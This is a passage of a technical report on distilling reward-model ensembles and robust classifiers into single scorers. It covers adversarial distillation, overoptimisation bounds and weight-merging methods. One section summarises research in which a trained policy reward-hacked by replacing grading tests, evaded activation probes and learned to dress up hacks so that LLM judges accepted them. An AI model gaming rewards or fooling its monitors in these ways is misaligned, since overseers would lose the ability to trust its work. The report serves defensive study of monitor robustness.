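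In the sine example, this search would soon move from 2 towards 2.5, where the student's score is too high, and training would correct the score. The search needs to target the student because the student has weak points of its own. Adding pictures altered to fool the teacher instead raised the robust accuracy of ordinary distillation only from 38.2% to 38.3%.

With ARD, the student of ResNet18 reached a robust accuracy of 50.2%, more than its teacher's 44.5%. On CIFAR-100, where ordinary distillation had failed, the student reached 27.6% and the teacher 28.4%. The same network trained adversarially without a teacher reached 22.8%. The student therefore kept 87% of the teacher's advantage over this stricter baseline. On CIFAR-10, the student of the WideResNet trained with TRADES kept only 36% of its teacher's advantage.

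Most of this robustness comes from training on altered pictures, not from the teacher. When Goldblum and colleagues used ARD with an ordinary ResNet18 as the teacher, which had no robustness, the student still reached 44.6%. Using the robust ResNet18 instead raised this by less than 6 points.

Training a MobileNetV2 with ARD took 41 hours, about as long as adversarial training, while ordinary distillation took 5 hours. A faster version of ARD took 5 hours but reached only about 37%. ARD also comes with no guarantee, because it protects only against changes that its search can find. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies adversarial distillation to certified robustness, which means a proof that no change within a given limit can alter the model's answer.

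### Matching the slopes

Shao and colleagues instead trained the student to match the teacher's slopes directly. They call the method knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment. Its loss is

L = a ℓ(s(x), y) + b T² KL(s(x), t(x)) + c ‖∇ℓ(s(x), y) − ∇ℓ(t(x), y)‖

where a, b and c are weights and ∇ is the slope with respect to the pixels. The last term is large when a small change to the picture affects the two models' classification losses differently. In the sine example, a similar term would reveal the slope difference of 1.57 even though the scores match. The method doesn't have to search for altered pictures, so it is cheaper than ARD.

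It raised the student's robust accuracy on ImageNet from 1.5% to 37.5%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 66.3% to 54.2%. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 5.97% to 17.81% with no loss of clean accuracy. ARD, again with labels making up half the loss, reached 20.73% in the same test, and the best combination of the two methods reached 27.50%.

Shao and colleagues claim a guarantee for the method. If no change within a certain radius alters the teacher's answer, no such change alters the student's either. They assume a "perfect student", whose loss is exactly zero on every input in the data, and models whose scores change in a straight line within the radius. Matching the score and the slope at x then means matching everywhere nearby:

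s(x + δ) = s(x) + δ · ∇s(x) = t(x) + δ · ∇t(x) = t(x + δ)

Here s and t stand for the raw scores.

The assumption of a perfect student, one with zero loss, undermines the proof. The loss includes the label term, which is zero only if the student is completely certain of the correct class. For a completely certain model, the slope of the classification loss is zero whatever the slopes of its scores, so aligning that slope with the teacher's achieves nothing. The argument works without the label term if there are only two classes and the models aren't completely certain. With more classes, the loss compares only one combination of the classes' slopes, so other combinations can still differ between student and teacher.

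The straight-line assumption also becomes less realistic as the changes get larger. On CIFAR-10, the student kept 71% of the teacher's advantage over an ordinary MobileNetV2 when the attacker could change each pixel by 1/255, but only 31% at 8/255. Shao and colleagues also derive a bound without these assumptions. The gap between the two models' losses on an altered picture is at most the sum of their losses on the clean picture, how far each model's loss departs from a straight line, and the difference in slopes times the radius. ARD reduced the difference in slopes from 1.96 to 0.57, about as much as direct alignment did (0.59). It also made the student's loss closer to a straight line, which may be why ARD held up better against larger changes.

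### Why a more robust teacher can be worse

*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that even the most robust teachers can produce students that are not very robust. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to pictures that the student's design can't learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 MobileNetV2 networks, using six methods with ten random seeds each. All 60 misclassified the same 8,979 of the 50,000 training pictures. For a much larger network, the number was 1,559.

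A large teacher may be confident about a picture that is too hard for its student. Lee and Chung prove, for a simplified two-layer network, that the student then memorises random details of the picture to reproduce that confidence. These details eventually outweigh what it has learned about recognising other pictures robustly. If the teacher is uncertain about the hard pictures, the student does not need to memorise them. In Lee and Chung's experiments on real pictures, the teacher's uncertainty on the hard pictures predicted the student's robustness well.

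This could help ensembles, because averaging lowers the teacher's confidence wherever its members' predictions differ. However, Lee and Chung's theory covers only single teachers, and all members of an ensemble may be confident about a picture that the student can't learn.

### Four teachers instead of one

The closest picture experiment to the question of this report comes from Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*. They distilled four ResNet-18 networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, into one network of the same design. The loss is

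L = CE(s(x′), α (1/J) Σⱼ tⱼ(x′) + (1 − α) y)

where CE is the cross-entropy, x′ is a picture altered to fool the student, J is the number of teachers, and α is the weight of their average prediction relative to the correct label. Unlike in ARD, the teachers score the altered picture. The labels also do less harm than in ordinary distillation, presumably because the student has to match them on altered pictures.

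The table shows the students' robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines several attacks. The "fast" teachers were adversarially trained with a method that uses less compute but left them slightly less robust.

| Teachers' training | CIFAR-10, one teacher | CIFAR-10, four teachers | CIFAR-100, one teacher | CIFAR-100, four teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.6 | 45.6 | 21.2 | 22.0 |
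| Fast adversarial | 47.1 | 47.5 | 23.4 | 24.6 |
| Full adversarial | 47.7 | 48.0 | 24.6 | 24.9 |

The same network trained adversarially without a teacher scored 47.0 on CIFAR-10 and 19.7 on CIFAR-100. Using four teachers instead of one added 0.3 to 1.2 points, while using any teacher raised the CIFAR-100 score by as much as 5 points. The smallest gain on CIFAR-10 was about twice the typical variation between training runs.

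Training several weak teachers can be a sensible use of compute. Fast adversarial training takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training, and full adversarial training takes about eight times as much, so four fast teachers take about as much as one full teacher. On CIFAR-100, the student had a robust accuracy of 24.6% in both cases, but the student of the four fast teachers was 2 points more accurate on unaltered images.

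It is unclear whether the ensemble was more robust than a single network, so it is also unclear how much robustness the student kept. Under a short PGD attack, four adversarially trained networks together scored 52.7%, slightly below the 53.6% of a single one. Under AutoAttack, the ensemble scored 51.6% and the single network 47.0%. If the AutoAttack scores are accurate, the student kept 21% of the ensemble's gain. But Maroto and colleagues found that some of the attacks in AutoAttack didn't work properly against the ensemble, and they called for further tests. The four networks probably share most of their weak points anyway.

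### Altered text

Words can't be changed by tiny numerical amounts as pixels can, so attacks on text replace, insert or delete whole words, or rephrase the input, while trying to keep its meaning. Students are vulnerable to these attacks too. In *RoSearch*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2021) attacked BERT and two students distilled from it using the AdaBERT and PKD methods. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the attack program replaced words with similar ones until the model gave the wrong answer.

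| Model | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (teacher) | 92.3% | 12.4% | 19.3% | 169 |
| AdaBERT student | 89.0% | 7.1% | 14.0% | 113 |
| PKD student | 90.7% | 6.2% | 14.7% | 121 |

When attacked, the students did worse than BERT, and the attacker needed about a third fewer attempts to fool them. But BERT was already so fragile that distillation accounts for only a small part of the students' losses under attack. Guo and colleagues didn't test small models trained without a teacher, so we can't separate the effect of distillation from that of size.

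The students had weak points that BERT didn't, and vice versa. Guo and colleagues found that the students correctly classified 54% and 56% of the texts that had fooled BERT. An attacker who can query only the teacher would therefore succeed less often against the student than one who can query the student directly.

Starting from a more robust teacher hardly helped the student. Adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 12.4% to 21.3%, but an AdaBERT student of an adversarially trained BERT scored 7.3%, up from 7.1%. Adding altered texts to the transfer set raised this to 7.9%. Adversarially training the student after distillation raised its accuracy under attack to 22.0% but lowered its accuracy on the original text from 89.0% to 73.4%. Searching for a more robust student design worked best, raising accuracy under attack to between 45.8% and 47.8% on different datasets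 with little loss of accuracy on the original text.

The guarantees from the image experiments don't apply to text, because they cover small changes to numbers and replacing a word changes the model's input by a large amount. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, and an attacker can use the slopes of the model's output with respect to those numbers to choose promising replacements. But most points between two words don't correspond to any word, so matching slopes there is weak evidence of how a model will respond to a replaced word. A jailbreak can also rewrite the whole prompt, and no guarantee that limits the size of a change would cover that.

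The basic approach of ARD can be applied to text. A developer could search for rewordings that fool the student, then train the student to give each one the ensemble's score for the original text, provided the rewording hasn't changed how harmful the text is. The word-filling method that Li and colleagues tested is similar, but it looks for text on which the student and teacher disagree. Searching for rewordings is much harder than searching for altered pictures, because the number of possible rewordings grows exponentially with the length of the text.

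Maloyan's review of defences for language models lists adversarial distillation and distillation from an ensemble of robust teachers as options, but reports no experiment with either. No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have distilled an ensemble of language classifiers in this way and then attacked the student, so it is unknown how much of the ensemble's resistance a student would keep.

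## Optimisation against a distilled reward model or monitor

An attacker searches for one input that fools the student. Training a policy against the student, or using it to pick the best of many answers, is a similar search over thousands of answers at once. The student's error on an answer is the ensemble's error plus its own error in imitating the ensemble, and optimisation favours answers where this sum is large and positive.

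### Adding imitation error to the best-of-K bound

The bound from Afrin and Shihab limits the expected overstatement of the winning answer to √(2v log K), where v is the variance of the ensemble's error. The following extension to a distilled student is derived here and does not come from their paper. It assumes that the imitation error is independent of the ensemble's error, averages zero, and is sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance w. If z is the ensemble's error and m the imitation error, then for every λ

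E[exp(λ(z + m))] = E[exp(λz)] × E[exp(λm)] ≤ exp(λ²(v + w)/2)

The rest of the proof stays the same, with v + w in place of v:

expected overstatement ≤ √(2(v + w) log K)

The table applies this to an ensemble of five with a correlation of 0.5, where each member's error has a variance of 1 and K is 1,000. The last column shows the average true quality of the chosen answer, assuming that quality and all errors are normally distributed and that quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

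| Scoring model | Total error variance | Bound on overstatement | True quality of chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 0.6 | 2.88 | 2.56 |
| Student, w = 0.1 | 0.7 | 3.11 | 2.49 |
| Student, w = 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.32 | 2.42 |
| Student, w = 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.90 | 2.24 |
| Single model | 1.0 | 3.72 | 2.29 |

The student loses its whole advantage over a single model once w reaches the variance that averaging removed (0.4 here), as with errors on typical answers. It keeps 72% of the ensemble's reduction in the bound at w = 0.1 and 47% at w = 0.2. These shares are the same for every K, so drawing more candidates doesn't by itself favour the ensemble over the student.

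Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the ensemble slightly overrates a confident tone, and the student has learned a cruder version of the same habit and overrates it more. The two errors then tend to occur on the same answers. If we assume nothing about how they are related, the bound becomes

expected overstatement ≤ (√v + √w) √(2 log K)

With w = 0.1 this is 4.05, which is higher than the single model's bound. The student's bound is lower only if w is below about 0.05.

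### Rare but large errors

The assumption about large errors matters even more. Suppose a student copies the ensemble exactly on 999 answers in 1,000 and overrates the other one by 10 points. The variance of its imitation error is about 0.1, as in the second row of the table. But a set of 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated answer, and such an answer is nearly always chosen because the best ordinary candidate scores only about 4. The average true quality of the chosen answer falls to about 1.1, compared with 2.29 for a single model.

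We can work out how bad this can get without assuming anything about the shape of the errors. If an answer scores higher than a fraction F of all answers, best-of-K sampling makes it K × F^(K−1) times as likely to be the final output. The average square of this factor is K²/(2K − 1), so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

average imitation error on the chosen answer ≤ (K / √(2K − 1)) × √E[m²]

For K = 1,000, the factor in front is about 22, so an imitation error with a variance of 0.1 can raise the chosen answer's score by as much as 7.1 points on average. The increase is 6.3 points in the example with one overrated answer in 1,000 but only 0.25 with normally distributed errors, even though the distillation loss is the same.

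*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that gains on one reward function carry over to a similar one. The proof also applies to a policy trained against the student, if the ensemble is treated as the true reward. However, it measures the distance between student and ensemble as an average over answers from the policy before training, and this average can be small even when the student's scores are far from the ensemble's on a few answers.

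In best-of-K sampling, the ensemble can catch these errors by rescoring the student's top candidates. For example, the student scores all 1,000 candidates, then the five-member ensemble rescores the top 20 and makes the final choice. This takes 1,100 scores instead of 5,000. The student's imitation error can then do harm only by keeping good answers out of the top 20.

### When the policy leaves the transfer set

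The analysis so far assumes that the imitation error has a fixed distribution, which is realistic only for best-of-K sampling. Afrin and Shihab also extend their bound to a search that adapts to earlier scores, provided the errors stay within the same limits given the search's full history. They note that this condition can fail when a policy and its evaluator change together during training.

In reinforcement learning, the policy moves towards whatever the student scores highly, including answers that the original model would almost never have written. Suppose an ensemble's score rises by 1 point for every 100 words up to 300 words and then falls at the same rate. If every answer in the transfer set is shorter than 300 words, a student that gives 1 point per 100 words has zero imitation error. When the policy starts writing 500-word answers, the student gives them 5 points, although the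 ensemble would give them only 1.

Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar gap between ordinary reward models. Optimising a policy for one model did not improve the policy's score from another model trained on the same data.

A KL penalty can slow the policy's drift from the initial policy. A distilled student would probably need a penalty between the one Coste and colleagues needed for an ensemble and the one they needed for a single reward model, but nobody seems to have measured it.

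### Distilling again on the policy's outputs

A developer can instead keep updating the student by periodically scoring a sample of the policy's latest answers with the ensemble and training the student on these scores. In the length example, the policy would soon produce some answers of 350 words. The ensemble would score them 2.5 where the student gives 3.5, and training would correct the student before the answers reached 500 words. This resembles adversarially robust distillation, except that the policy finds the inputs that the student scores wrongly.

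Rescoring some answers with the ensemble can take little extra compute. If the student scores a million answers and a five-member ensemble rescores 5% of them, the run needs 1.25 million scores, plus the compute for training the student. Scoring every answer with the ensemble would take 5 million.

In *RoboAlign-R1*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a model that predicts videos of robots at work. Their teacher was a single judge with 8 billion parameters, which graded videos on six qualities such as following instructions and obeying physics. They distilled it into a student with 98 million parameters, which reduced the computation needed for rewards more than tenfold. After every fixed number of policy updates, the teacher scored new videos and the student trained on those scores.

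The teacher gave the finished video model 8.52 out of 10 and the best competing model 7.74. This is encouraging because the policy had trained against the student, not the teacher. A blinded human study also supported the ranking. But the comparison with other video models doesn't show how much the updates helped, or whether training directly against the teacher would have worked better.

Updating the student only on the latest outputs can make it forget what it learned from earlier ones. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this problem for a reward model that learns to tell a teacher's answers from those of the policy being trained. Once a type of bad answer disappears from the latest outputs, the reward model no longer trains on it, even though the policy could produce it again. To prevent this, the paper mixes new answers with a pool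 of older ones. The same method should work for a distilled scorer, whose transfer set could keep some answers from every stage of training.

Another safeguard is to limit how much the policy can gain from an overrated answer. *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards* (2025) distils a reward model from one teacher's judgements, mostly of the policy's own answers. During reinforcement learning, an answer gets no positive reward if its final result differs from a reference result treated as correct. As long as the reference is right, a wrong answer gets no positive reward, however much the distilled model overrates it.

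Training the student on new outputs from the policy can reduce only the imitation error. In the formula, w shrinks towards zero but v remains, so the student's bound can't fall below the ensemble's 2.88. If the ensemble overrates the new answers, the student learns to overrate them too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the reward from the four evaluators kept rising while accuracy fell, and any student that copied those evaluators would have learned the same error.

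### How monitors hold up during training

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) measured how well monitors work when a policy trains against them. None of the monitors was a distilled ensemble, but a distilled monitor would face the same pressure. The policy, a small language model called Qwen3-4B, trained in three environments with flawed rewards. In a coding task, it could replace the tests that graded its work. In a medical chat, it got partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, and in a biography task, it could earn more by inventing facts. The researchers ran each set-up ten times.

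They used two kinds of monitor. One was a judge, a large language model that checked the policy's answers for reward hacking. The other was a probe, a small classifier that read the policy's internal activations. When the monitor flagged an answer, the system either reduced its reward (a penalty) or left it out of training (screening).

In the coding task, the policy still learned to hack in most runs with simple penalties from either monitor. Wong and colleagues then simulated less accurate monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct verdicts. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training.

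A policy can't learn to exploit random errors. An undetected hack earned 3.5 points and a flagged one earned 0.5. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, hacking earns 0.8 points on average, less than the roughly 1.25 points for an honest attempt. If the misses are random, the policy can't change that rate. But if a monitor catches only half of the hacks written in a certain way, those hacks earn 2 points on average, and training reinforces them. A student's imitation errors are also systematic, because it gives the same answer the same score every time. Its accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how long it will withstand optimisation.

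The policy evaded the probe in two stages. It first used hacks that the probe had misclassified from the start. After hacking had become its main behaviour, its internal activations also shifted in ways that made the probe less accurate. Against the judge, the policy learned to present its hacks in ways the judge was more likely to accept.

The policy's methods for fooling one judge also worked on others. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training dropped by 43%. On the same outputs, the accuracy of three other judges that the policy had never trained against dropped by 30% to 34%. If this also happens with distilled monitors, a policy that learns to fool the student will also fool some of the ensemble's members, and the ensemble's scores will be less useful for correcting the student. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have reduced the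 loss of accuracy.

Screening prevented the shift in activations, but the policy could still exploit the probe's existing mistakes. With the judge, screening brought no benefit. Weak penalties didn't stop hacking. Stronger penalties stopped it more often, but they also gave the policy more to gain from evading the monitor. At the highest penalty setting, 40% of runs ended with a policy that gave only wrong answers.

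The judge's general ability seemed to matter more than its accuracy before training. Four judges were about equally accurate beforehand, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. The policy solved 19.4% of the coding problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3 235B. This suggests that a small distilled student could match its ensemble on a fixed test and still be easier to evade. The researchers say they would need to test more judges to be sure that general ability matters more.

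Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on outputs from three earlier runs that had no monitor. The probe suppressed hacking in repeats of those runs and in new runs, but in the new runs the policy's activations shifted about as much as they did with an ordinary probe. A student distilled on the outputs of one training run may likewise be less reliable in the next.

For the other two environments, they made the monitors flag more answers and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also switched to a more capable judge and used the probe for screening. The table shows how much each design reduced the rate of reward hacking compared with no monitor.

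| Environment | Monitor | Original design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | 22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | 23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | 9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | 86.2 points |

The improved judge worked in both environments, but the probe did poorly on biographies. The probe caught 68% of the bad examples in its training data but only about 30% of the hacks that appeared during training.

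### When the teacher rewards bad answers

In on-policy distillation, the student is itself the language model that writes the answers. It writes an answer, a teacher model calculates how probable it finds each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, point out that the teacher acts as a reward model here. The training signal for each token is

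log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

They compared a successful run with one that collapsed, using problems from a mathematics competition. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct answers | Cut off at length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, JustRL-1.5B | 39.3 | 13.8 | 0 |
| Its student, before | 20.9 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Its student, after | 37.1 | 16.5 | 0 |
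| Teacher, Qwen3-4B | 19.6 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Its student, before | 0.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Its student, after | 5.4 | 99.4 | 38.0 |

Almost every answer from the second student ran to the length limit, and many were repetitive. Yet its training loss had settled as smoothly as the first student's, and it had learned to favour the answers its teacher scored highly. The problem was the teacher's scoring. Before training, the student occasionally wrote long, repetitive answers, and the teacher scored these above the student's other answers, possibly because repeated text is easy to predict. The teacher almost never wrote such answers itself, so the quality of its own writing did not reveal the problem.

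Two changes helped while the teacher stayed the same. When Cui and colleagues excluded from training any answers that reached the length limit, average accuracy on four competitions rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting with a student that had already trained on worked solutions prevented the collapse and raised accuracy to 16.4%, though this student was also better to begin with.

Here the policy was exploiting the teacher's own errors, since there was no distilled scorer between the two. A distilled scorer fails differently, by giving an answer a higher score than its ensemble would. The failure here corresponds to a large v in the formula, not a large w.

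The experiment still matters for anyone updating a scorer on a policy's outputs, because the ensemble has to score answers unlike any it was trained on. In that case, keeping suspicious answers in the transfer set with a low score that the developer sets by rule would be safer than excluding them. If they were excluded, the student would have no target for them and might score them highly.

### No direct test so far

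A limited search found no experiment that distils an ensemble of reward models into one scorer and then optimises a policy against both. In the closest work, Fisch and colleagues distilled several reward models directly into the policy, so their student never served as a scorer for another model to exploit.

*RM-Distiller* (2026) trains policies against a distilled reward model. Its student has 3 billion parameters and learns from one large language model, either GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B. The experiments compare different ways of distilling a reward model, so they don't measure how much of an ensemble's robustness a student keeps.

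*Sat-EnQ* (2025) distils an ensemble of models that estimate how much future reward each action will bring, rather than an ensemble of reward models. A single network learns the ensemble's average estimate by squared error, then continues training on rewards from its environment, which can correct some of its imitation errors. A distilled reward model has no such source of correction unless the developer provides one.

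A direct test could use the gold-model set-up of Gao and colleagues. Researchers would train one policy against a single reward model, one against an ensemble and one against a student distilled from that ensemble, then compare the policies' gold scores after the same amount of optimisation. Scoring the third policy's answers with the ensemble throughout training would also show when the student started to rate them higher than the ensemble did.

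## Other ways to fit an ensemble into one model

Besides distillation, there are other ways to get some of the benefit of several reward models with the compute needed to run one. A developer can let the ensemble members share most of their weights, merge their weights after training, or train one model to estimate its own uncertainty. Researchers have trained policies against most of these models, so the results give some idea of how well a single model can resist reward hacking.

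| Method | What the members share | What stays separate | Cost to run | Disagreement in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several heads | All layers but the last | The last layer | About one model | Available, but limited |
| Learned uncertainty (PURM) | Everything, as there is only one model | Nothing | About one model | Replaced by a prediction |
| Averaged weights (WARM) | The starting model | All weights, until merging | One model | Lost |
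| Merged experts (UMM-RM) | The starting model and some layers | The other layers, until merging | One model | Lost |
| Averaged light ensemble (LatentBE) | Most weights | Small scaling factors, until merging | One model | Lost |

### Several heads on one backbone

A multi-head reward model runs the input through one shared network, called the backbone, which produces a list of numbers h(x). Each head then computes its own score from that list:

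rᵢ(x) = wᵢ · h(x)

where wᵢ is the list of weights for head i. Extra heads cost almost nothing. In a reward model built on Google's Gemma-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, a head has 2,048.

*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared a reward model with three heads to an ensemble of three full reward models. Both used the minimum of the three scores as the reward. The reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, and a gold model with 6.7 billion parameters measured true quality. When the policy was trained against a single reward model, its gold score rose and then fell. The three-head model reduced this overoptimisation and led to gold scores similar to those from the full ensemble. It also took less compute to train, because it needed one pass through the preference data, while each full model was given three.

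This is the most direct evidence that one model can match a small ensemble under reinforcement learning. However, the full ensemble may have been easy to match because its members started from the same fine-tuned language model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles gain much more when their members come from separate pretraining runs.

Heads can also disagree only about what the backbone represents. Head i's scores for two answers differ by wᵢ · (h(x₁) − h(x₂)), which is zero for every head if the backbone gives both answers the same output. If the backbone doesn't encode whether a citation is real, each head will give an invented citation the same score as a real one.

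Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, built a ten-head version of Gemma-2B. They first trained one complete reward model, then added nine heads, froze the backbone and trained only the heads. The result takes up 9.34 GB, compared with about 90 GB for ten separate models. Training the complete model took 51 hours, and training the heads took another 7.

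The heads' scores differed noticeably, and the average variance of the ten scores was above 4 on four sets of test answers. The heads also differed in how much better they scored one answer than another, so the variation wasn't just due to different scales.

Much of this disagreement may come from the heads' random starting weights. With a frozen backbone, the usual loss for preference pairs is convex in a head's weights, so it has no separate local minima. Ten heads trained on the same data would therefore give nearly the same scores if trained long enough. Banerjee and colleagues trained them for half a pass through the data. The disagreement can still be informative, because training moves the heads least in directions that the data rarely cover, but its size depends on when training stops.

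To use the disagreement, they changed the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. The policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − σ²(x, y) log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where r is the mean of the ten scores, σ² is their variance, and π and π₀ are the probabilities of answer y under the trained and original policies. Moving towards an answer costs more when the heads disagree about it. They trained 80 small policies this way and 80 with an ordinary penalty. A separate, larger reward model judged the results. The share of policies that ended up worse than the original fell from 29% to 5%, while average quality was about the same.

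The comparison doesn't isolate the value of knowing where the heads disagree. The ordinary penalty had a weight of 1, and the variance was usually well above 1, so the new penalty was also stronger overall. A uniform penalty of the same average strength might have prevented some of the bad runs too.

### Models that predict their own uncertainty

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, replaced the single score with two outputs, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The model, called PURM, treats an answer's reward as a normal distribution with these values. The probability that people prefer the first of two answers is then

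P = average of sigmoid(z), with z drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂²

where the sigmoid function turns a difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts both outputs so that the preferences in the data become as likely as possible. It needs no labels for uncertainty, because a wrong prediction costs less when σ is large. Suppose the model scores the preferred answer 2 points lower than the other. With no uncertainty, it gives the correct preference a probability of 12%. If z has a standard deviation of 3, the probability rises to 28%. When the model ranks the answers correctly by 2 points, the same standard deviation lowers the probability from 88% to 72%. Training therefore increases σ where the model tends to be wrong and reduces it where the model tends to be right.

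Sun and colleagues compared PURM with ensembles of five reward models and with the Bayesian Reward Model Ensemble (BRME). BRME is a multi-head model with an extra training stage that teaches each head to output a variance. During reinforcement learning, it balances the ordinary reward against the lowest score from any head. All the reward models used Llama-3.1-8B, and the policy was Qwen2.5-3B. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of correct choices on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which the policy's answers beat GPT-4o's, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

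| Reward model | Accuracy | Highest win rate | Training steps to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 82.9 | 49.1 | 640 |
| Ensemble of five, mean | 84.8 | 47.0 | 896 |
| Ensemble of five, minimum | 82.4 | 50.3 | 896 |
| Ensemble of five, variance penalty | 84.0 | 47.8 | 896 |
| BRME | 81.4 | 40.7 | 832 |
| PURM | 84.2 | 54.7 | 960 |

PURM did better than all three ensembles in reinforcement learning while using about a fifth of their compute. BRME delayed the decline for three-quarters as many steps as the ensembles did, but its best policy was clearly worse than the best policy trained with a single reward model. A later peak therefore doesn't show that a reward model is more robust, since the policy may just be learning more slowly.

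It is less clear that PURM succeeds by recognising unreliable scores. Its penalty doesn't use σ directly. It uses the average overlap between an answer's reward distribution and those of other answers. For two normal distributions, the overlap is

√(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that are far apart. The final reward is μ minus 10 times the average overlap.

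This penalty can favour an overrated answer. Suppose all other answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (σ) of 1. A new answer with a mean of 1 and the same σ loses 8.8 points, but one with a mean of 6 loses only 0.1, because its distribution hardly overlaps with the others. When the 6 is a mistake, the penalty helps only if the model also gives the answer a large σ. With σ = 5, it would lose 4.4 points. Even so, the overlap penalty worked better in the experiments than subtracting a multiple of σ.

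The overlap also makes the tests of PURM's uncertainty harder to interpret. When the researchers reversed a growing share of the training labels, PURM's uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell, as it should. The uncertainty of the five-model ensemble and BRME did not follow this pattern. But with half the labels reversed, the data contain no consistent preference, so a reward model will tend to give all answers similar scores. The score distributions then overlap more, even if σ carries no information. PURM was also more uncertain about mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than about familiar chats, which could be partly because the scores were closer together.

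### Averaging weights instead of scores

A developer can also train several reward models and average their weights into a single model. Ramé and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as WARM (weight averaged reward models). The reward models start from the same model and train with different settings, such as learning rates.

Averaging weights gives almost the same result as averaging scores when the members are close together. Let θ̄ be the average weights of J members, dⱼ the difference between member j's weights and this average, and s(x; θ) the score that a model with weights θ gives to input x. Then

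average of the members' scores ≈ s(x; θ̄) + (1/2J) Σ dⱼᵀ H dⱼ

where H describes how the score curves as the weights change. There is no term proportional to dⱼ, because the differences from an average add up to zero. The gap between the two kinds of averaging therefore shrinks with the square of the distance between members. Halving the distance cuts the gap to about a quarter.

For members that are far apart, averaging the weights can destroy the model. Take a tiny network with two internal units:

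s(x) = a₁ max(0, b₁x) + a₂ max(0, b₂x)

With a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₂ = b₂ = −1, the score is x. A second network with the units in the opposite order, a₁ = b₁ = −1 and a₂ = b₂ = 1, also gives x. Each weight averages to zero, so the merged network gives every input a score of zero, even though both members give the same scores as each other. Networks trained from different random starting points usually have their units arranged differently. Members that start from the same pretrained model tend to keep the same arrangement, which is why WARM needs a shared starting point.

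This requirement rules out members from separate pretraining runs. Heads on one backbone have the same limitation. Distillation, however, uses only the members' scores, so the members can come from different pretraining runs or even different companies.

Merging also discards the members' disagreement, so a developer can't apply the minimum or a variance penalty afterwards.

### Splitting a model into experts and merging them

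Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, create the members inside one model. They copy its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, to make eight "experts". One expert is always active and contributes 75% of each layer's output. For each token, a small router chooses two, four or six of the other seven experts, which contribute the remaining 25%. After training on preference data, the method merges the experts into ordinary layers:

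merged weights = 0.75 × shared expert + weighted sum of the other seven

A short extra training stage on 1,000 preference pairs sets the seven weights, which add up to 0.25. Fu and Xue describe the merged model as inspired by an ensemble, not an exact copy of one.

They tested the method on TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters:

| Reward model | Training time | Time per batch of 32 answers |
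|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1 hour | 382 ms |
| Experts, not merged | 1.5 hours | 914 ms |
| Experts, merged | 2 hours | 382 ms |
| Ensemble of four | 4 hours | 1,544 ms |

In reinforcement learning, the merged models trained with four or six routed experts generally led to higher gold scores than the ensemble of four or WARM with three members. When GPT-4.1 nano compared the policies' answers, the policy trained with the six-expert version beat the one trained with the ensemble's mean score in 22.0% of comparisons, lost in 17.6% and tied in the rest. The policy trained with the four-expert version did worse than the ensemble-mean policy, winning 11.8% of comparisons and losing 17.1%.

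With six routed experts, the merged model led to a higher peak gold score than the unmerged one, but the score then declined, while the unmerged model's score generally kept rising throughout training. With four, the merged model reached high scores sooner and stayed fairly stable. The result also depended on the shared expert's weight. At 10% the policy hacked the reward, and at 90% its final gold score was the lowest of the four settings tested.

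Some of the reward models were too weak to support firm conclusions. On a helpfulness test, the ordinary TinyLlama model picked the preferred answer 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The merged model reached 57.6% and the ensemble's mean reached 55.0%. The gold model had 13 billion parameters but was trained on the same preference data as the models it judged, so it could have learned the same mistakes.

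### Averaging a light ensemble during distillation

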